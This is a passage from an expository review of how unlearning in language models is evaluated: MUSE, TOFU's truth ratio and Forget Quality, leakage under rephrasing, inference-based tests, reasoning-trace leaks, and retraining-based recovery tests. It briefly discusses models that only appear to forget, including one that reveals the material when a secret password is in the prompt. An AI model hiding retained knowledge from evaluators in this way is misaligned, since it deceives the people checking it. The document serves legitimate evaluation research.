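The instruction training restored three quarters of the 24 points of KnowMem that unlearning had removed, bringing the score nearly back to its level before unlearning. VerbMem barely changed, and the final model's score was lower than that of a model never trained on the articles. Klochkov concluded that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

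Another possible explanation is that the instruction training repaired the model's general ability to answer questions. Its MMLU score had dropped by about seven points and then recovered completely, so some repair took place. But if repair alone explained the result, we might expect a similar jump on the retain-set questions, which have the same format and come from the same kind of article. Their score rose by only 2.2 points.

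This check is weaker than it looks, because unlearning had lowered the model's score on those questions by only 3.6 points, leaving little to regain. The score before the instruction training is more informative. At that stage, the model could still answer questions about the retained articles almost as well as before unlearning, so a general inability to answer cannot explain its much lower score on the forget set.

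More importantly, repairing the model's general ability to answer questions would explain how the answers came back, but it would not teach the model what a particular BBC article reported. If the unlearning had hidden the articles' contents by damaging that ability, the model would still have retained those contents.

Klochkov's main results do not include a reference model with the same instruction training, which could have shown whether that training alone explains the result. Such training might raise any model's KnowMem score a little, for example by teaching it to leave out irrelevant words. But it seems unlikely to raise the reference model's score by the roughly 25 points needed to explain the result.

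It is also unclear which unlearned model Klochkov repaired. The caption to these results names a longer run of the method, but that run had an average KnowMem of 24.8 and an MMLU score of 19.5. The starting values in the table are much closer to those of a shorter run, which had an average KnowMem of 40.0 and an MMLU score of 31.0, although the starting VerbMem was higher than in either run. The results appear to come from a single model, so it is more certain that a rebound happened than how large it was.

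Klochkov also printed a few answers, chosen for illustration. One question was which three German nuclear plants went offline one Saturday. A model unlearned with NPO produced only asterisks when asked to continue a news article, but it named all three plants correctly. They were Germany's last reactors, and their closure had been planned for years, so the model may have learned the names before it was trained on any BBC article. Questions like this help a reference model reach 33.1.

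### The truth ratio

MUSE grades what a model writes. TOFU's main forgetting score instead uses the probabilities the model gives to answers that somebody else has written.

TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors, or 4,000 in total. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write them from preset details about each author, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. In an early trial without these presets, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions.

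The truth ratio measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer to a question than to false ones. It uses a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning may have made the exact wording in the training data unusually probable. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five false answers in the same style. In one example, the paraphrase gives an author's "primary literary genre" as historical fiction, and a false answer changes this to romance.

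For each answer, the researchers take the probability the model gives it and correct for length, as described earlier. Then

truth ratio = (average probability of the five false answers) / (probability of the paraphrased correct answer).

Suppose the false answers score 0.3 on average and the paraphrase scores 0.6. The ratio is 0.5, so the model scores the true answer clearly higher. If unlearning changes these scores to 0.16 and 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the model scores true and false answers equally on average.

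A reference model's truth ratio is not necessarily 1, because the model assigns some true answers a higher probability than the false ones even without having been trained on them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that Llama 2's average truth ratio on the 400-question forget set was 0.51 before unlearning and 0.67 for the reference model. The reference model also had an average ROUGE-L of 0.40, although its training data did not include the authors in the questions.

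A model can also reach a similar ratio while still stating the fact in its answer. In the example from Li and colleagues where the unlearned model replied "She mainly writes in English", unlearning had raised the truth ratio from 0.37 to 0.66. A model that lacks the knowledge gets about the same ratio on average, but the comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used a smaller Llama model.

### From truth ratios to Forget Quality

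Forget Quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's. The researchers compute the ratio for every question in the forget set with both models. For any value, they then find the share of each model's ratios at or below it. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5 and 35% of the reference model's are, the gap at 0.5 is 0.25. The largest gap at any value is *D*.

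The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test turns *D* into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget Quality is this p-value, so a score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a score below 0.05 conventionally means the models are distinguishable.

Maini and colleagues checked that the test does not separate models that all lack the relevant knowledge. They compared reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using questions about authors absent from all three training sets, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. None of the four unlearning methods they tried on Llama 2 scored above 0.01 when the task was to forget two authors.

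A high p-value is weak evidence that two models are the same, especially with few questions. With *n* questions, the gap counts as significant at the 0.05 level if

*D* > 1.36 × √(2/*n*).

The threshold is about 0.30 for the smallest forget set (40 questions) and 0.10 for the largest (400 questions). A gap of 0.15 gives a Forget Quality of about 0.77 on the smallest set and about 0.0002 on the largest. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, also uses the score for a set of just 20 questions about a sales contract, where the threshold is 0.43.

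The score has a second weakness, which Maini and colleagues pointed out themselves. A model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the reference model. They therefore report Forget Quality together with Model Utility, the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A single value near zero pulls the whole Model Utility score down. One comparison in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* shows why both scores are necessary. The highest Forget Quality for two forgotten authors, 0.016, belonged to a variant of gradient ascent whose Model Utility was zero.

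The choice of paraphrase matters too. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget two authors. Forget Quality, which they report as a base-10 logarithm, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. The second figure is still a clear failure, at about one in 100,000, but a researcher comparing methods would see a large improvement. Yet the model still answered some questions with the original text word for word, including the jobs of one author's parents (a florist and a game developer). The unlearning had changed the probabilities the model assigned to GPT-4's paraphrases, and the truth ratio does not use the original wording.

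This is the reverse of the failure in the "English" example, where the original sentence became improbable but a paraphrase did not. A score based on any fixed set of answers can miss a fact that the model would express in other words.

Cho and colleagues proposed comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the data, using answers the models generate themselves. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and measure the probability that the other model assigns to them. On this measure, many methods left the model further from the reference model than it had been before unlearning. These methods therefore imitate the reference model poorly, but the measure doesn't show how much knowledge remains, because a model that has lost the facts and writes nonsense would also be far from the reference.

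### Asking the same questions differently

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared Forget Quality with what models reveal under more persistent questioning. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it.

Two of the methods change the prompt and leave the weights as they are. Their Forget Quality fell steeply as the forget set grew, which Gupta and colleagues took as a sign that the methods break down with more material. The number of questions can explain the drop on its own. ICUL, one of the two methods, scored 0.405 with 40 questions and 0.006 with 400. Working backwards from these scores through the test gives a largest gap of about 0.20 with 40 questions and 0.12 with 400. Small samples tend to exaggerate the gap, so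 ICUL may not have improved, but the lower score is not evidence that it got worse.

The other four methods, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, change the weights. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and AltPO also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers. Gupta and colleagues used each method to make a model unlearn two authors, then tested the result. A second language model reworded each of the 40 questions in eight general ways, changing its framing or the form of answer it asked for. If an attempt failed, the second model revised the wording and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any reply above 0.2 counted as a leak.

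| Method | Forget Quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The three methods with a Forget Quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of replies. RMU leaked the most and had the lowest Forget Quality, but this is weak evidence that Forget Quality ranks it correctly, because its result differs from NPO's by roughly one question. With 40 questions, the test can return only a limited set of values. A largest gap of five questions gives 0.919, and a largest gap of six gives about 0.77.

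Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post about the study, presents the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The results suggest that clever questioning only partly explains the leaks. The plainest of the eight framings, which does little more than ask for a full factual answer, produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. For three of the four methods, this was above the average across all eight framings. Multiple-choice framings produced the fewest leaks, at 45% to 70%. Forget Quality does not examine the answers a model writes, so a model could score 0.999 and still answer fairly ordinary questions about the material. Gupta and colleagues did not report how often the judge found leaks in replies to the unaltered questions. That figure would have separated the effect of the rewording from the effect of the new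 measure.

The study's 1,280 replies all concern the same 40 questions about two authors, so a different pair might give noticeably different rates. Because of the retries, the percentages describe what a persistent questioner can obtain, which is more than an ordinary user would see.

The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In the first of the other three, a SimNPO model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The true answer was a florist and a game developer, but the reply scored 0.739 and counted as a leak. The second reply was also false but scored 0.213, just above the threshold. The third revealed the true answer but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover different methods and framings, so the 70% agreement is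 not an estimate of the judge's overall accuracy.

The florist example resembles the earlier one, in which a false birthplace in an otherwise correct sentence got a high ROUGE-L score. The judge's scores correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.924 across all replies, so the judge may often have rewarded shared wording as well as shared facts.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, without any strategic rewording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked. This time they used no judge and counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3, so the figure isn't comparable with the percentages for English. They also gave no baseline from before unlearning, when the model might have scored almost as low in these languages because it had learned the biographies in English. A correct reply in Arabic shares no words with an English reference answer, which may be why Arabic,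 Hindi and Japanese all had a leakage rate of zero. In German, the rate was 10% for each of the four methods. The low overall figure is therefore weak evidence about whether unlearning carried over to other languages.

The English results do have a baseline from before unlearning, but none from a reference model, and some of the answers are easy to guess. One of the two authors is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the study's main example of a leak is a SimNPO model's reply that correctly gave his birthplace as Kuwait City. Another reply that counted as a leak described him as male. A model that was never trained on his biography could get both right. Reference models can also share a good deal of wording with TOFU answers they were not trained on (the ROUGE-L for Llama 2 was 0.40). The judge tracks ROUGE-L so closely that reference models might often pass a threshold of 0.2.

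Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. The AltPO model correctly answered that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The NPO model reproduced a 27-word answer about the second author's parents word for word, despite its Forget Quality of 0.919. These models had clearly kept some of the biographies. But without a leakage rate for the reference model, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% came from retained knowledge rather than guesswork.

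## Removed facts that can be inferred from facts that remain

Rewording a question still tests for the removed fact itself, but a model that has really lost that fact may know others that imply it. Suppose a developer removes "A is C's grandmother" from a model that also knows that A is B's mother and that B is C's mother. The model may now fail every question about C's grandmother, however the tester words it. A user can still work out the missing fact by asking the model who C's mother and B's mother are, and the model may be able to make the same inference.

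### Testing removal against fixed rules

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call a fact deeply unlearned if it no longer follows, under a given set of rules, from the facts the model still knows. They call the unlearning superficial if the fact is gone but still follows from the rest.

In the family example, the rule is that a mother's mother is a grandmother. Deep unlearning means removing "A is C's grandmother" and at least one of the two facts that imply it, "A is B's mother" and "B is C's mother". This quickly gets harder as the model knows more. If the model also knows that D is B's sister and that A is D's mother, removing "A is B's mother" is no longer enough, because the model can infer it from the facts about D. The developer has to remove one of those facts too, or remove "B is C's mother" instead.

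Wu and colleagues score each method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set of necessary removals that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A model that loses only the grandmother fact has lost one of two necessary facts, so its recall is 0.5. This score is generous, because the fact can still be inferred from those that remain whenever recall is below 1.

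To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules about families, and fine-tuned four models on the facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact with little other damage, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 at a recall of at least 0.8. At that level, removing one family relationship also removed almost a quarter of everything else the model had learned about these people, and someone might still be able to deduce the relationship. Accuracy fell more on other family facts than on birthplaces and jobs.

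### Drawing a graph from what the model believes

There is rarely a complete set of rules for inferring one fact from others. Someone who attends board meetings and signs executive decisions is probably, but not certainly, a company's chief executive. A model's confidence in the supporting facts may also be only moderate. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty.

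The researchers start from YAGO3-10, a public collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as a company and a building it owns. For each removed fact, the researchers take the first of its two things, look up everything within three links of it in YAGO, and ask the unlearned model whether each possible relation holds. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They then repeat the process from the things the model has confirmed, and keep only facts on a path of at most three links to the second thing. These facts form a small graph of what the model still confirms about things related to the removed fact.

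The model's confidence in each fact comes from the probabilities it gives the three answers, after a correction that brings them closer to how often the model is right. Wei and colleagues summarize the probabilities as entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. A fact enters the graph if "Yes" is the most likely answer and *H* is at most 1.

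Suppose that after unlearning the model gives these probabilities:

| Fact | Yes | No | Unknown | Entropy | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is C's grandmother | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 | no |
| A is B's mother | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | yes |
| B is C's mother | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | yes |

The judge is a stronger language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how well the removed fact follows from the graph and the entropies. It sees only these and is instructed not to use outside knowledge. Under its instructions, a single path of uncertain facts should get about a 3, the lowest rating at which the removed fact counts as reasonably inferable.

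The final score is the average fall in this rating, as a fraction of the rating before unlearning. If the grandmother fact was rated 5 before unlearning and 3 after, the score is (5 − 3) / 5 = 0.4. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also compute a direct score by showing the judge only the removed fact and the model's confidence in it. If that rating fell from 5 to 0, the direct score would be 1, and the unlearning would look perfect.

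### How large the gap is

Wei and colleagues ran the test on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion, using 200 facts that each model had known before. They compared five methods: gradient ascent, NPO, training on random labels, and two methods called NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which also train on material to keep. Each method changed either all the weights or a small added set (a technique called LoRA), and worked from either plain sentences or questions. That makes 40 combinations, and the inference score was below the direct score in every one. These are five of them:

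| Model | Method | Direct score | Inference score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NPO, LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama | NPO, LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama | SCRUB, all weights, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen | NegGrad+, all weights, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen | SCRUB, all weights, questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

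The researchers stress the relative drop, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the combinations. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because many of the direct scores were already close to zero. One method's score fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but even the higher score showed almost no forgetting. The direction of the result is very consistent, but the absolute gap is modest, averaging about 0.09 across the 40 combinations and never exceeding about 0.30.

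A small gap isn't necessarily a good result either. In the last row of the table, the two scores are nearly equal, but the model also changed its answers to 39% of questions about neighbouring facts that it was supposed to keep. The removed facts were hard to infer partly because so many of the facts around them were gone too.

Some of the published examples are closer to rewording than to inference. One model lost the fact that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., and the judge recovered it from the fact, still in the model, that he worked there. Others are real inferences but uncertain. Bridgewater Township borders Bernardsville, which is in Somerset County, so Bridgewater is probably in that county too, though neighbouring towns can lie in different counties.

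To check the judge, the researchers compared its ratings on 50 graphs with those of three PhD students and found a strong correlation. In one disagreement, about the location of Mooresville, North Carolina, the students gave a 4 because of a chain that placed a whole county inside one town, while the judge gave a 1. Wei and colleagues count this as a path that the judge missed, but the judge's rating might be the better one, since a town doesn't normally contain a county.

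The most important limit of the test is that the judge does the reasoning. The test measures what a capable outsider could infer from the unlearned model's answers, which doesn't show that the model would make the same inferences itself.

### Asking the model to make the inference

The benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* does test the unlearned model with questions. Those about real-world facts require the removed fact as an unstated step. For example, if the model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the tester might ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. This reverses the grandmother case, because the removed fact is now a premise and the tester looks for its consequences.

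The benchmark tests six kinds of reasoning, including chains like this one, elimination of alternatives, and working backwards from a false consequence. Unlearning a Llama model with NPO removed 71.9% of its original accuracy on direct questions, 60.6% on chains, 31.4% on elimination and 26.8% on working backwards. Testing this model with direct questions alone would therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge unlearning removed.

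But that pattern is not general. Forgetting looked weaker on chains than on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and stronger in the other eight. Elimination questions revealed more in 12 of the 18, perhaps because a model can sometimes rule out wrong candidates without knowing the right one. A failure on a two-step question is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lost the fact or unlearning may have damaged its ability to combine facts.

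### Does an inferable fact count as retained?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for unlearning. Wei and colleagues count a fact as unlearned only if a strong adversary cannot infer it from anything the model will still reveal. This definition makes sense for privacy, because someone who wants a family relationship kept secret gains little if a stranger can recover it with two questions instead of one.

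Comparison with a reference model gives a different answer. A model trained on the two mother facts, but never on any statement about C's grandmother, can still infer who she is, so a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well. None of these inference studies reports how a reference model would score, so they can't distinguish a failure to remove the fact from an inference based on other facts the model knows.

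The mother facts are also useful in themselves, since B may want the model to know who her mother is. Wei and colleagues open with the example of a model that forgets Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Preventing the model from inferring the forgotten fact would mean also removing a fact about the mountain's appearance or a fact about geology.

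A follow-up by several of the same researchers shows what such demands can cost. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, took 100 Harry Potter facts with many supporting paths and compared three choices of what to unlearn: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they could find, or the targets with just enough supporting facts to break each path they had found. The results for NPO with retain-set training were:

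| Model | Facts unlearned | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| | all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| | just enough to break the paths | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| | all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| | just enough to break the paths | 0.883 | 89.1% |

The forgetting score here differs from the one in the earlier study. It measures how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact on each supporting path has fallen, and any wrong answer on a path counts as a complete break. A model can therefore score perfectly even if the removal has ruined its other abilities. After gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma had a forgetting score of 1.000, but every neighbouring answer had changed and it scored zero on a general reasoning test.

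Breaking each path at one point is clearly better than removing everything, at least on Qwen. But the procedure removes the facts in which the model has the least confidence, and confidence doesn't measure how much a fact matters to the people involved. In the family example, it would probably make the model forget that B is C's mother, because the probability of "Yes" was 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for two goals. If the goal is confidentiality, inference tests are appropriate, and the developer may have to accept losing some legitimate knowledge. If the goal is to undo the effect of certain training data, a successful inference is weak evidence that the removal failed, unless a reference model could not make the same inference. Some experimenters avoid the problem by choosing facts that nobody can infer from one another.

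### When the written reasoning still contains the answer

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Removed knowledge can appear in the trace as well as the answer, so *REDaCT* (2026) and other recent methods aim to remove it from both. *REDaCT* defines unlearning for such models as removing the forget set's influence from both traces and answers.

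The first benchmark for this was *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025), an extension of TOFU. Yoon, Jeung and No had GPT-4o write a reasoning trace for each of TOFU's 4,000 questions about fictional authors, imitating traces that DeepSeek-R1 had produced about real authors. They fine-tuned a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on the traces and answers, applied several unlearning methods, and scored forgetting separately for the traces and the answers, with 1 meaning complete forgetting. Because a model may keep its reasoning steps but reorder them, they compared each original step with the most similar step in the new trace.

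One method trained the model to answer "I don't know" without changing its reasoning traces. When the model had to forget two authors, the method scored 0.92 on answers and 0.08 on traces, because the model still reasoned through the problem much as before and then declined to answer. Replacing the traces with reasoning that gradually becomes uncertain gave more balanced scores, 0.68 for answers and 0.53 for traces, but damaged some of the model's other knowledge. With 20 authors, the "I don't know" method scored only 0.26 even on answers.

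Removed knowledge can also resurface when a model skips its reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No forced some unlearned models to answer with no reasoning or very little. One method seemed to have erased the answers completely under normal conditions, but the model's output still overlapped heavily with them when it answered without reasoning. A tester who uses only one mode may therefore miss knowledge that appears in the other.

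Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found a similar problem with knowledge from models' original training. They applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous subjects. Accuracy fell to about 31% for both, not far above chance. Yet a judge found that 20% of the smaller model's traces and 31% of the larger one's still included relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. Before unlearning, the figures were 72% and 86%, so RMU had suppressed most of this material. Some of what remained may be general background that a reference model would also have.

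The larger model also became worse at unrelated reasoning, with its average score on three mathematics and science tests falling from 66% to 49%. The researchers' own method reduced leaks to 1% or less and kept most of this ability. Without the part that protects reasoning, the method reduced leaks equally well in the smaller model, but that model then scored zero on all three tests. A trace full of irrelevant text counts as free of leaks, so a low leakage rate is weak evidence of successful removal unless the model is also shown to reason.

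### What a leaking trace proves

In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether the difference between the trace and the answer measures what the weights still hold. They trained a reasoning model on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and had it restate the author's biography in its trace. They then applied NPO to the answers only. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the unlearned model completed it in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers.

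Next they left the weights alone and replaced the trace with a short, neutral sentence. The phrase then appeared in 37% of answers, and in 20% when the trace was empty. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacements raised the rate to nearly 100%. The weights were identical within each comparison, so the answer rate depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. On another model, the gap was minus 92 points because the model often left out the marker that ends the trace, so the scoring program treated the trace as empty.

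This undermines the gap as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the model had forgotten the phrases. They were invented and the prompt supplied only their beginnings, so a model that wrote one out in full had presumably kept the rest in its weights. In both this experiment and the "I don't know" method in *R-TOFU*, the researchers had trained the model on the traces and then left them out of the unlearning, so we would expect the traces to survive. The WMDP results bear more directly on how often traces leak when nobody has trained the model to recite them.

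Other studies suggest that reasoning traces can also understate what a model knows. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models that have unlearned a real person can still answer questions about them. For famous people, the model reconstructed the removed name in its reasoning in over 74% of cases. For obscure people it never did, so a search of the traces for the name would have found nothing, but the model still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly.

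The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. *STaR* (2026), for example, runs all its experiments on the R-TOFU questions and the same 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring also often depends on a language model's judgment. *CiPO* (2026) uses a judge model to rate from 0 to 1 how far a trace retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what counts as a hint.

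### Planning and open-ended problems

Most tests of unlearned models use short factual questions. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers evaluate most methods on single facts or question-answer pairs. Tests described as varied often vary only the format. For example, the benchmark in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) covers 200 well-known people in four formats that all require a short fact: ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time.

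*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that models with the same multiple-choice result could differ widely when they had to write their own answers. Some produced malformed text, which a multiple-choice score would not show. However, having models write their own answers is still a form of question answering.

UNLEARN, a method described in the survey, is one of a few exceptions. Its developers tested forgetting on whole tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, so they were trying to remove a problem-solving skill. The mathematics tests in the reasoning-model studies instead check for damage to an ability that the model should keep.

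There seem to be no published tests of planning in a removed subject. Such a test might have a model unlearn a city and then ask it to plan a week there, taking into account trains, opening hours and weather. The results would be hard to interpret, because a good plan could come from general knowledge of cities or from details in the prompt, and a bad one could mean that unlearning had made the model worse at planning anything. A reference model would help with both problems, but somebody would still have to grade the plans.

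The closest published design is in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), which proposes removing a known result, such as a theorem, from a model along with everything that leads to it, then supplying basic axioms and tools and asking the model to derive the result again. A proof checker would verify the derivation, which avoids the grading problem. The proposal aims to test whether models can make discoveries, so a successful derivation would count in the model's favour, whereas in Wei and colleagues' test, inferring a removed fact from what remains counts as a failure of unlearning. A derivation shows discovery only if the removal was complete, so the proposal calls for a separate check that no trace of the original result is left.

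## Training on some removed facts and testing on others

Checking that no trace of a fact remains is easier when the fact can't be inferred from anything else. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test from such facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tune an unlearned model on most of the facts it was supposed to lose, then test it on the facts they held out.

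### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by what someone could learn from the model's weights, not by what the model writes. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. In a hypothetical second world, it was founded in 1949, and a developer trained the same kind of model on that world's texts and then applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the date completely, someone who inspected the two unlearned models could not tell which world each came from. Their weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in any way that depends on the date.

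In symbols, *Y* is the answer to the question, θ is the model's weights after the original training, and *U*(θ) is its weights after unlearning. The method fully removes the information if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0.

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 bits, if the weights don't help in guessing the year, to 1 bit, if they fully determine it. If someone could use the weights to name the right year 90% of the time, the mutual information would be at least 0.53 bits.

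Zero is the wrong target score under this definition too. A model that always chose the wrong one of two years would score zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could get the right year by picking the other one.

The definition only works for questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out the WHO being a million years old, but not to tell whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949. The definition also doesn't require the model to remain useful, since replacing all the weights with random numbers would satisfy it. Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a large model, because that would mean training many copies in imaginary worlds where the facts are different. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it from how many answers they can recover.

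### Why the facts must be independent

Deeb and Roger randomly divide the facts to be removed into a training group, *T*, and a test group, *V*. The developer makes the model unlearn both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the model on *T* and measures its accuracy on *V*. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on *T*.

The split works only if the facts are independent. In the grandmother example, fine-tuning a model on the two mother facts would give it enough information to answer the question about the grandmother, so a correct answer would not show that it had retained that fact. By contrast, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help a model work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975.

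If the removed facts are independent of each other, the tester can train the model on hundreds of them and treat a correct answer about the others as knowledge it retained after the removal. Retraining on the whole forget set would risk teaching the model the answers again.

Retraining on *T* can improve the model's answers on *V* because the developer applied unlearning to both groups together. If the method mostly taught the model to avoid answering a certain kind of question, then training it to answer some of those questions may stop it from avoiding the rest.

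A reader of Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) objected that the test may be too strict. Even if all knowledge of Harry Potter were removed from a model perfectly, the removal might leave a gap shaped like the missing knowledge, and a little fine-tuning on the books might then restore all of it. This worry is reasonable for a connected story, where one detail suggests another, but it does not apply to independent facts. If neither the weights nor the training facts carry any information about a date, fine-tuning cannot recover it.

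A low score is harder to interpret, because Deeb and Roger's formal goal is an unlearning method that keeps accuracy on *V* low under the best possible attack, and retraining on *T* is only one attack. Retraining might fail if the model stored each fact in a different place, since recovering some facts would then do little to recover the others. The discussion under Roger's post describes a worse case, in which a model appears to have forgotten the material but can still produce it when the prompt contains a secret password.

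To see how well the test detects knowledge hidden person by person, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still had the knowledge. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The retain set was other birthdays of the same kind, so the model had to hide some people's birthdays and keep giving other people's. After unlearning, it got 35% of the unlearned birthdays and 82% of the retained ones right. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. This is good evidence that the test can detect such hiding, though the researchers created it artificially.

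### The four sets of facts

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Set | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into largely unrelated subjects | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | A filtered version of the WMDP benchmark on hazardous subjects | Original training |
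| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

They divided the facts to be removed into five groups of 157. In each of two runs, they retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth, using a different test group each time. They averaged the results. With 314 test questions in total, the margin of error is at most about 5.5 percentage points.

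GPT-4o wrote the unlearning data as plain sentences based on the questions, such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain." Retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, which for this fact had the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The formats differ deliberately, because an unlearning method should remove a fact regardless of how it is phrased.

They tested three methods. The first, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second is RMU. The third trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option, for example that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978.

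For their main results, Deeb and Roger considered only models that kept at least 95% of their original accuracy on the retained material. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned model had to score at least 57%.

### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on *V* after the same retraining).

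Suppose that after retraining, the original model answers 80% of the test questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 70.4%. The recovery rate is 0.704 / 0.80 = 88%.

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with multiple-choice questions could improve any model's score. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more methods. Their Llama model scored 63.2% on Years before unlearning, but two of the unlearned models scored 68.3% after retraining. Dividing their score by the original model's score without retraining would give a recovery rate of 108%.

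The recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. In the example above, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 0.25 / 0.80 = 31%. If the original model scored only 60%, guessing would give 42%. One way to correct for guessing is to subtract 0.25 from both accuracies before dividing. The 88% in the example then becomes 0.454 / 0.55, or 83%.

### What came back

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. RMU and gradient difference had greatly reduced accuracy before the retraining, so they would have looked successful on an ordinary test. Training on false statements had reduced accuracy less. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released with the WMDP benchmark, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

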